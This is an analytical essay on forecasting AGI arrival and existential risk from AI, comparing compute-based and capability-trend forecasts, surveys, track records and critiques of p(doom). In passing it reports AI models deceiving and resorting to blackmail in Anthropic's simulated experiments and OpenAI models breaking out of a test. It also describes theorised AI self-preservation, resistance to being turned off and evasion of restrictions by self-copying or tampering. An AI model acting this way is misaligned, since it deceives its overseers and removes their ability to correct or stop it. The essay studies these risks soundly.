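One approach estimates how much computing power AGI would need and projects when developers will have it. The best-known example is the Biological Anchors report, which Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2020. It used estimates of the human brain's computing power as a guide to the requirement, and gave a median date of around 2050. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND, report that newer data on trends bring the central estimate from models of this kind to around 2030. (Language models drafted most of the review's text, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.)

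Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude, and no one has shown that matching it would be enough for AGI. An error in the estimate changes the forecast date less when the computing power used for training grows faster. Developers have increased the computing power used to train leading models about four- to sixfold a year since 2010. At fivefold growth a year, a thousandfold error moves the date by only about four years. If growth slowed to a doubling every three years, the same error would move it by about thirty years.

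The other approach extrapolates what AI systems can do. METR, a non-profit that tests them, measures the length of tasks that a system can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the tasks would take a skilled human. According to Sarma and colleagues, this time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, possibly faster towards the end, and reached nearly five hours with Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025. After five more doublings, it would be about 160 hours, or a month of full-time work. That would happen in late 2028 if each doubling took seven months, or in the summer of 2027 if each took four. Some tentative extrapolations in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) similarly have AI systems automating months-long AI research projects by mid-2028.

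What a month-long horizon would mean is less clear. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had based the AI Futures Project's forecasts on METR's measurements, but wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which horizon would be long enough to automate programming, or whether any finite one would. People also disagree about whether the trend will accelerate, which can greatly change the predicted date.

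In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam doubts that METR's measurements describe real work. METR's tasks need answers that a program can mark as right or wrong, and he argues that this selects tidy tasks over the messy ones of everyday work. He points to data from inside OpenAI and Google that show much shorter horizons on actual research. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If he is right, the chart overstates both the current horizon and its growth rate, so the forecast date of AGI moves later by more than the fixed number of months that correcting the current horizon alone would add.

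The AI Futures Project has looked for other trends to extrapolate, including company revenue and how much AI speeds up software engineers. Its newest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), relies most on a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR also guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues concluded in November that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They mean an AI good enough that a company would rather do its research with AI and no humans than with the best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

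The group's separate extrapolations gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the calculations use the same METR estimate or Anthropic's own data, and an error in either would shift many of them together. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration this large by November. The surprise could mean that AGI is closer than the group thought, or that the estimate of the acceleration is too high. TheZvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

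The November forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much, whereas the p in R = p × q is the chance of AGI whether or not anyone does. If there is a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent AGI within the window, a 50% forecast that assumes no slowdown becomes 35%.

### Surveys, panels and forecasting platforms

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group that has questioned published AI researchers since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, describes the latest round, carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Respondents put the chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than humans, at 50% by 2042.

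AI Impacts sent nearly 20,000 invitations, about 10% of recipients replied, and the analysis included 1,580 responses. The organisers think researchers at the leading AI companies are under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences and in the journal that AI Impacts sampled. The answers also predate every model released in 2025 and 2026.

The 80% chance before 2100 and the roughly 40% chance by 2050 mentioned earlier come from a newer survey, by the Forecasting Research Institute, of its expert panel. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, the institute ran the survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a human. That is a higher bar than matching capable humans.

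On platforms such as Metaculus, anyone can submit a forecast, and the platform combines the forecasts and scores each person when the answer is known. Metaculus forecasters have done well on precise short-term questions. In early 2026, their median date for AGI was about 2033. Forecasting questions need a checkable test, though, and Sarma and colleagues think this makes Metaculus's definition of AGI easier to meet than many common ones. People also have less reason to think hard about a question that nobody will settle for decades.

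Individual forecasters sometimes give probabilities for several dates. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander puts the chance of AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He considers the early dates possible because the length of tasks AI can complete is growing exponentially and AI could speed up its own development. The later dates allow for a possible shortage of computing power from about 2028 and for limits that may be hidden by current systems' other weaknesses. He includes the years after 2045 in case he is wrong about everything.

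Estimates depend on who is asked as well as how they are asked. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the expectations of Anthropic's staff with those of American adults. It found that 91% of the staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. Staff see new systems earlier than the public, but they also chose to work at a company founded on the expectation of powerful AI, and the comparison cannot separate the two influences.

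### The forecasts over the same windows

Most of these forecasts give probabilities for only one or two dates, so comparing them over the same windows requires an assumption about the years between. Assuming a constant hazard works surprisingly well. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that researchers in the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2047. With a constant hazard, that implies an 11% chance by 2027, close to the 10% the researchers gave. They also gave a 50% chance that all occupations would be fully automatable by 2116. A constant hazard then implies a 10% chance by 2037, which matches their answer. For the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, a hazard of about 2.1% a year reproduces both the 40% chance by 2050 and the 80% chance by 2100.

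Each window in the table starts when the forecast was made, except Laplace's, which starts at the end of 2026. The sign ≈ marks figures interpolated this way and rounded to the nearest 5%.

| Forecast | What has to exist | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, if nobody slows development | at least 35–65% | higher | higher | higher |
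| Metaculus, early 2026 | AI that passes the platform's test | ≈35% | ≈60% | ≈90% | ≈100% |
| Astral Codex Ten | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | ≈35% | ≈55% | ≈80% | over 75% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | ≈20% | ≈35% | ≈65% | ≈95% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI better than the top tenth of professionals in 90% of non-physical work | ≈10% | ≈20% | 40% | 80% |
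| AI Impacts, December 2024 | All occupations fully automatable | ≈5% | ≈10% | ≈20% | ≈50% |
| Laplace's rule, 70 failures | Whatever counts as success | 5% | 11% | 25% | 51% |
| Davidson, central estimate, 2021 | Programs as good as any human at virtually any cognitive task, at no greater cost | under 8% | about 8% | 8–20% | 20% |

If we leave out the two rows based on the record of failure and, for now, the question about occupations, forecasters roughly agree on the chance of AGI over 25 years or longer but disagree widely about the next four years. The remaining forecasts run from 80% to nearly 100% for 2100, and from 40% to somewhere above 90% for 2050, a factor of about two and a half at most. For 2035 the highest forecast is at least three times the lowest. For 2030 they run from about 10% to 65% or more, a difference of over sixfold.

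With q = 0.1, the total risk is between 4% and 10% for the 2050 window, and between 1% and 6.5% or slightly more for the 2030 window. The claim that p could be anything is much closer to the truth for 2030 than for 2050 or 2100, but even for 2030 none of these forecasts is near zero.

These estimates are mostly medians, and individual forecasters disagree more than the medians do. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute's panel estimated the chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous unsolved questions in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. The question was precise, so different definitions can explain little of the gap. Someone who thinks AGI may be impossible can also reasonably reject the whole upper part of the table.

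### How much depends on the definition of AGI

The two AI Impacts questions show how much the wording can matter. In the December 2024 round, researchers put the date by which there is a 50% chance at 2042 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and at 2098 for the automation of all occupations. Their answers imply a chance by 2050 of roughly 65% on the first question and 20% on the second. Yet an occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every occupation.

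Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date partly to full automation of labour requiring economic deployment as well as capability. But *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes the question as asking when occupations become automatable, not when they are actually automated. Portfolio reports that the organisers do not know why the gap is so large. Framing probably explains at least some of it, because people thinking about whole jobs notice obstacles that they overlook when thinking about tasks. This is a reason to trust the surveys less, since respondents with a settled view of the chance of AGI by a given date should not give answers decades apart to such similar questions.

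Other differences in definition can change the estimated date. Scott Alexander's median estimate is that AI will take ten years to go from being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to actually doing half of them. His median for going from that same ability to being obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in most fields is four years. His date for AGI could therefore move by a decade depending only on which milestone counts as AGI.

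On the loosest definitions, AGI has already arrived. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a survey of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews in early October 2026. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks it was not trained for. Of those who answered, 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, 19.4% expected it in three to five, and 3.9% thought it impossible. But 52.4% said AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough. So at least 18% think both that a breakthrough is needed and that AGI either exists or will arrive within five years. These two views fit together poorly, so the researchers may not have had one clear idea of AGI in mind.

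insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted in September 2026 that the company's new model, Astra, might mark the start of the AGI era. If AGI in this sense exists, p = 1 and the total risk is simply q. This does not settle much. The conditional risk then has to cover everything that follows from Astra and its successors, so the doubt about when more capable systems will arrive moves out of p and into q.

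Someone with a demanding definition of AGI may still expect it soon. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants AGI to have the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed training a system only on knowledge from before 1911 and testing whether it can work out general relativity, as Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) explains. In October 2026 he expected AGI in two to three years. Sarma and colleagues also found that people who share a definition, an employer and the same data often still disagree about dates. They attribute much of this disagreement to different views on whether larger versions of present systems will be enough for AGI or whether it needs new ideas.

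### How the forecasts have moved

Nearly all the forecast dates have moved closer. In successive AI Impacts surveys, the year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence went from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The Metaculus median went from about 2070 in 2020 to 2033 in early 2026. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), Hassabis said AGI was five to ten years away in December 2025, then gave a date of around 2030 in May 2026 and 2028 or 2029 by October. He has also acknowledged using some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take the technology seriously, so his dates may be partly advocacy.

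Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of past predictions which found that forecasters tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years ahead whenever they were asked. The AI Impacts surveys do not fit that pattern, because the predicted wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in 2024.

The AI Futures Project's dates moved later at first and have since moved earlier. In April 2025 it published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and rapidly improves itself. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo had already moved his median date for that acceleration from 2027 to 2028, and other team members had later dates. In December, the project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than before. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation earlier,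 from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the November update brought the automation of AI research to 2027. Each change followed new evidence or a better model, but a forecast for 2027 or 2030 that moves by years within months can't yet support a precise value of p for a short window.

Forecasts that keep moving in the same direction also suggest that the forecasters reacted too slowly. Forecasters who use their evidence well should be as ready to move their dates later as earlier. The dates in the surveys may still be too late, although a few unexpected advances could have caused the same changes.

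### How earlier forecasts turned out

No forecast of AGI has come true in a way everyone accepts, so the only track record is for forecasts of smaller steps. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared about eighteen months of these forecasts with what happened. In August 2025, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it reached that level in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of the year, but the companies passed $100 billion by July.

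The largest error concerned mathematics. Researchers in the December 2024 AI Impacts survey gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians have not yet formally validated the result. Todd chose which forecasts to discuss and had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but his own forecasts were among those that turned out too slow.

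Bold public claims have done worse. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, had settled five by September 2026 and counted only one as correct, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The failures included predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete, that it would write 90% of code, and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picked these claims because they were loud, and five are too few to establish a rate. Taken with Todd's list, though, they show that AI has passed tests early, while predictions that it would soon replace people at work have often failed. Todd and most other forecasters were also right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output by now. This record is a reason to raise p if AGI means doing well on tests, but it gives less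 support for an early date if AGI means doing whole jobs.

Success on these questions may not carry over to AGI. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 past forecasts about AI, in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier forecasts that had already failed. AI researchers know the technology but have little practice at forecasting, while superforecasters are practised at forecasting but know less about the technology. Nobody knows which group's opinion should count for more. Sarma and colleagues therefore rate specific dates for AGI as a weak signal, and the growth in computing power, the scale of investment, and the general movement towards earlier dates as strong ones. They may overrate the movement towards earlier dates, since they also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, and can therefore all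 be wrong together.

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) makes a harsher version of this complaint in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, arguing that the AI industry and its investors benefit from promises about AGI that are too vague and distant to check. This is a fair criticism of some forecasts. Lee notes that the State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ended its list of predictions for the coming year with "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. The report grades its own predictions each year, and it counted two of the previous ten as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. Without a definition, it is hard to see how anyone will grade this one. The Forecasting Research Institute stated what would count as AGI, so its forecast can eventually be shown to be wrong.

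## Can a probability be justified without past cases or an agreed theory?

A forecaster who defines AGI clearly may still have no good reason for the probability she gives. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no estimate of existential risk from AI has a good justification, and that governments should not act on any of them. They reissued the essay in October 2026, when such estimates were getting more attention than ever, and wrote that the new estimates were no more rigorous than the old ones.

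Narayanan and Kapoor object specifically to using these forecasts in public policy. They accept forecasting as an academic exercise and think it may help companies, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute as part of its expert panel. But they argue that a government that limits people's freedom, for instance by restricting the release of open AI models, owes those people a justification they could reasonably accept. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only with past cases, a theory, or personal judgment.

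### Past cases

Statisticians call a group of similar past cases a reference class, and choosing one always takes some judgment. The choice matters little when an insurer estimates a driver's accident risk, where it might change the estimate by 20%. Political events leave more room for judgment. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, pointed out that a Greek exit from the eurozone could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For human extinction through AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build superintelligence or would lose control of it.

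The Cosmos Institute essay *Not Even Wrong* argues against p(doom), the informal name for a person's estimate of existential risk from AI. In support, it cites the philosopher Alan Hájek, who argued that under every interpretation of probability, people have to decide what kind of event a one-off event is before they can give it a probability. His point applies just as well to ordinary estimates. A patient may be a smoker, a keen runner and a woman of sixty, and the survival figures for those groups differ, but her doctor can still give a useful prognosis if the figures are not too far apart.

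The lack of a single correct reference class does not rule out a probability. How widely the answers vary between reasonable classes matters more. For p, Davidson's comparisons with other ambitious technologies helped to give a range of 1% to 18% by 2036. The comparisons for q are much further apart. New machines have never wiped out the people who built them, whereas the spread of humans drove many other species to extinction. The estimate of q could therefore be almost zero if AGI is more like a machine, or large if it is more like a new species.

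Governments plan for dangers with very few past cases. Nuclear weapons have been used in only one war, with several close calls since, but officials still have to judge whether a given move would make another nuclear attack more likely. Risk managers generally work with rough probabilities, and few of them could produce a large set of closely similar cases. This is a good reason not to reject every rough estimate on principle, but it does not show that a particular estimate of q is good enough to use, since people may need a number and still have no way to get it.

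### A theory

Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids large enough to cause a global catastrophe, though nobody has seen one hit the Earth. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can use the relationship between size and frequency to estimate how often large ones should occur. They can also use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to calculate how large an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and end agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this estimate because the system is purely physical. The risk from AI depends on technological progress and on how people govern it, for which no comparable theory exists. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind forecasts based on the brain's computing power far shakier than those about asteroids, and such forecasts estimate only p.

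Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, asked what a theory of q would have to include. They considered the hypothesis that virtually any goal, if an AI pursues it to the extreme, will lead to human extinction. The usual argument for this is that people cannot specify their values perfectly, that an AI with a slightly wrong goal would have reasons to take apart its surroundings for resources, that humans need those surroundings to live, and that a powerful enough AI would get around any restrictions. To test the argument, a formal model has to contain the things the argument is about. (Similarly, nobody could test the claim that a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves by using a model in which it stays still.) Kovarik and colleagues therefore set these conditions:

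- The things people care about, such as happiness or being alive, cannot be basic items in the model. A model in which the AI chooses between actions labelled "help" and "harm" assumes away the difficulty of specifying a goal.
- The AI must be able to change or dismantle virtually anything in its environment.
- Some of the outcomes must represent human extinction.
- The AI must have at least one way around its restrictions, such as using other people, copying itself, tampering with the restrictions, or doing something its designers did not foresee.

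The model's designers must also have tried to make it reasonably accurate. For a rigorous proof, experts must also be able to find a nearly optimal strategy for the AI and prove that it is nearly optimal. They can do this for some versions of poker, but poker lacks most of the dynamics on the list. The real world has all of them and is far too complicated to solve. A model complex enough to meet every condition may always be too complex for proofs. Researchers could experiment instead, but that may require building more and more powerful AI, which increases the danger if there is one. Kovarik and colleagues concluded that existing scientific methods might be unable to assess the risk of extinction from AI, whether or not the risk is real.

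Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether the hypothesis is true. Their standard of proof is also higher than a probability needs, since we can have good grounds for thinking a bridge might collapse without proving that it will. They accept that a model too complex to solve could still be useful for experiments, and that the question might split into smaller ones that simpler models could handle. The paper has no bearing on p, because they assume an arbitrarily powerful AI and leave open whether anyone could build one.

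### Personal judgment

Without past cases or a theory, a forecaster has to rely on judgment, and forecasters' judgments about AI differ enormously. Narayanan and Kapoor take their main evidence from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022 and which they consider the best exercise of its kind. AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. Their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 were:

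| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The medians differ by a factor of about eight. An expert at the 75th percentile and a superforecaster at the 25th differ by a factor of at least 100. Few people changed their minds, although the organisers offered money for persuading others. Narayanan and Kapoor were most struck by the participants' written reasons. Hardly anyone used a quantitative model, especially for what would happen after somebody built powerful AI. Some speculated that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the Earth to make computers run faster. Others thought it might look for resources in space and leave people alone.

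The institute then brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%. A wide gap is unsurprising given how the participants were chosen, but Narayanan and Kapoor note that much of the disagreement came from differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

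*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found a similar division among 111 AI experts. One view is that AI is a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own, that people can always turn it off, and that others overstate the danger. The opposing view is that AI is an uncontrollable agent that will come to resist being turned off. Only 21% of the whole sample had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. The least worried experts knew least about AI safety concepts. They may have missed some of the evidence, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about its dangers.

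Disagreement on this scale shows that many of the estimates must be badly wrong, but one group may still have better reasons than the other. Defenders of such estimates usually hold a Bayesian view, on which a credence need not be based on a frequency. It has to be coherent with the person's other credences and change with the evidence according to Bayes' rule.

Coherence is a stricter test of probabilities than it sounds, and it doesn't require past cases. A product manager at Metaculus, replying to Narayanan and Kapoor, unintentionally gave an example that fails it. In her example, a sceptic puts existential risk from AI at one in a million. The sceptic also sees a 1% chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and would raise the estimate of existential risk to one in a thousand if that happened. But 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000,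 so this scenario alone carries ten times the risk that the sceptic assigned to all scenarios together. At least one of the three numbers has to change.

The same defender argued that people who avoid numbers are still forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is "negligible", a word readers will interpret differently. Readers also interpret numbers differently. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%.

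Her best example of a useful number for a one-off event is the Russian invasion of Ukraine. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of an invasion before 2023 at 34%. By 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying Russia would not invade, they had raised it to 70%. The invasion began on 24 February. This shows that a group of forecasters can combine evidence better than some commentators when there are things to count, such as troops on a border, but there may be nothing comparable to count for extinction through AI.

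Coherence alone does not justify a probability, since a person can be coherent at 1% or at 95%. The Cosmos Institute essay objects that coherence is not the same as empirical content. When the merchant John Graunt calculated in 1662 that about 36 of every 100 children born in London died before the age of six, anyone could check his figure against the parish records. No outcome would show that a p(doom) of 30% was wrong, but that is true of any single probability between 0 and 1. A dry day does not refute a 70% chance of rain. People trust a weather forecaster because it rains on about 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance. The question is whether forecasters of existential risk could earn trust in a similar way.

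### Track records and small risks

Narayanan and Kapoor think they could not, and support this with a thought experiment. Forecaster F always knows and reports the true probability of an event. Forecaster G does the same, except that he never reports less than 1%, so he exaggerates every smaller risk. The two forecasters predict different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts each would have to make before there was a 95% chance that F had the better score.

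One common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better. If an event's true probability P is below 1%, G's expected score is worse than F's by (0.01 − P)², which averages about 0.00003 for P between 0 and 0.01. Since only one event in a hundred has a probability that low, G's average disadvantage over all his forecasts is about 0.0000003. Luck affects the scores far more than this, so separating F from G takes on the order of a trillion forecasts. With the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more severely, it still takes about a hundred million. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that systematic exaggeration of small risks is "simply empirically undetectable."

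That is too strong, because much of the difficulty comes from the set-up. If F and G forecast the same events, most of the luck affects both equally and cancels out, so about 100,000 forecasts would be enough. If all the questions were about events with true probabilities below 1%, about a thousand would be enough, because around five of the events would happen, whereas G's forecasts imply ten. If the true probabilities were around one in a million, three hundred questions would usually be enough to show G's error, because he would expect three events and almost certainly see none. Asking a group of forecasters many questions about rare events could therefore show whether they exaggerate small risks.

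The result also might not apply to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without giving any evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe her, because the two subjects have so little in common. A good record on a thousand unlikely coups and floods would be more relevant to extinction than a record on elections, but it would still be weak evidence that a forecaster can predict whether an AI will escape human control. Nobody would be alive to score a correct prediction of extinction.

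The tournament tried to avoid waiting for outcomes by scoring people on how well they predicted each other's forecasts. This method has worked about as well as ordinary scoring for questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies. For AI, Narayanan and Kapoor worry that people will start from the medians of the last tournament. Future estimates could then converge without new evidence.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates are too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, and a high p(doom) can signal commitment among people who work on AI safety. Scoring rules may add to the bias. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to err upwards. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out reasons why estimates might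 be too low, because they think people who want to restrict others' freedom have to justify it. That argument is about who has the burden of proof and doesn't support the low estimates. They also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but as a reader pointed out beneath the essay, it is hard to be confident about that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably.

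### Evidence that fits every theory

A 2026 argument raises the problem from within the Bayesian view. Its author calls a probability canonical if every reasonable scientific framework arrives at about the same value from the available evidence. The risk from asteroids is canonical because new observations of their orbits move everyone towards the same estimate. The author argues that probabilities of unprecedented catastrophes are non-canonical, even for an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power.

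Suppose q is 50% on one theory of AI and 1% on another. An alarmed forecaster is 90% confident in the first theory, so her overall q is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 45%. A calmer forecaster gives the first theory only 10% and gets about 6%. By Bayes' rule, a new observation multiplies each forecaster's odds on the first theory by the likelihood ratio, which is the observation's probability on the first theory divided by its probability on the second. Both theories may predict that AI will go on improving for years without a catastrophe. If so, another such year has a likelihood ratio of 1, and neither forecaster should change her odds.

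Economists who follow Charles Manski call a quantity like q partially identified. The evidence limits q to a range, here 1% to 50%, and the starting assumptions determine the point within it. A preference for simple theories may not help, because what counts as simple depends on the concepts a person starts with. Bostrom has compared building AGI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive today will eventually die without it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, answered with a parable about people who welcome an approaching asteroid because they hope it will make them immortal. The two analogies make different outcomes seem like the default.

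New evidence can also push people's estimates in opposite directions. If an AI finds many unknown security flaws in software, one forecaster may see a dangerous ability and the other a helpful tool for defence. The gap between their estimates could then grow as easily as shrink.

The author concludes that p(doom) falls within a range, because the gap between two frameworks' estimates has a mathematical limit that depends on how different the frameworks are. The argument therefore gives some support to the claim that the inputs have no single defensible value, but it doesn't support the claim that the total risk can take any value.

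A commenter questioned whether the evidence is so unhelpful. If aliens whose planet had never been hit by a meteor saw an object the size of the Moon heading towards it, they could predict the result from physics alone. The commenter thought that a sufficiently patient reasoner could similarly settle the argument over AI by using the world's huge amount of information about algorithms, economics and politics. The author agreed about the meteor, because everyone accepts the physics, but replied that even a large amount of data doesn't help if it fits both theories equally well.

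Much therefore depends on how close the likelihood ratio is to 1. In the example above, three independent observations, each ten times more probable on the safer theory, would bring the alarmed forecaster down from 45% to about 1.4% and the calmer one to about 1%. The author shows that starting assumptions decide the answer when the theories make the same predictions, but whether they do is a factual matter. Rival views of AI do seem to make different predictions about some things people can already observe. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* describes experiments in which Anthropic's researchers saw models behave deceptively and, in simulated settings, resort to blackmail. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked another company. Someone who expected AI to remain a tool without goals of its own should have found this behaviour more surprising than someone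 who expected it to act as an agent. The ratio is therefore probably above 1, but how far above is open to dispute, partly because some of the experiments were meant to provoke bad behaviour.

The Cosmos Institute essay doubts that such findings can be turned into a probability of extinction, since nobody has a model that connects the two. But it recommends that researchers test, for example, whether models beyond a certain level of ability resist correction. If the results should make people more or less worried, they are evidence about q, even if no one can say exactly how much q should change.

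The non-canonical argument comes with a remedy along these lines. People with rival theories could agree in advance on an event that would have to come before a catastrophe, and on what it would mean if it happened. One suggested event is an AI system acquiring $100 million of illicit computing power on its own. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) had already taken a similar approach, using interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to produce 75 forecasting questions whose answers should be informative about the risk from AI. This approach helps only if people on both sides expect the answers to move them in the same direction.

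The author also raises a problem about definitions. Nobody can ever confirm that a loss of humanity's potential is permanent, because people might still recover later, so any test that gives an answer after a finite time will sometimes be wrong. This is a real difficulty for a worldwide tyranny, but it hardly applies to extinction or to an observable substitute, such as the death of a tenth of the population.

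### How much of this applies to p

Most of these arguments are about q or the total risk, but Narayanan and Kapoor think that forecasting AI milestones is possible and useful, and that someone who has predicted earlier milestones well deserves some trust about later ones. They discuss a Metaculus question on whether machines will match humans before 2040, to which over 1,300 forecasters gave a combined probability of 96%. The question defines success by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, and they agree with the 96% on that definition. They reject it as a forecast of AGI because exam results do not even show whether AI can replace workers. They write that if they accepted the same figure for real AGI, they would favour making a safe transition to it a global priority.

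Their doubt about p is therefore mainly about what the forecast refers to. The other obstacles are smaller for p than for q. Most forecasts of AGI by 2050 are in the tens of per cent, so exaggeration of tiny risks is not an issue. Forecasters also have a record on smaller steps towards AGI, but none on extinction. The main theories of AI progress make different predictions about the next few years. Larger systems should soon take over longer and messier work if present methods are enough for AGI, but progress on such work should stall if AGI needs new ideas. Each year without AGI is also evidence against the fastest forecasts, whereas a year without a catastrophe may be no evidence about q.

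This does not make p precise. AGI will arrive at most once, forecasts for 2030 differ more than sixfold, and the next few years may produce little evidence against the view that machines can never match human thought. The record is also less helpful for stricter definitions of AGI, because past milestones are a better guide to when AI will pass exams than to when it will be able to outmanoeuvre governments. So no exact figure for p is defensible, but the claim that no estimate is defensible is too strong. That claim is more plausible for q, because the rival theories there have been tested less.

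### The dispute of autumn 2026

Total risk became front-page news on 9 September 2026, the day after AI researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. He added that the company did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Financial Express reports that the figure was his own view, not Anthropic's, and that he later described the risk from present models as low.

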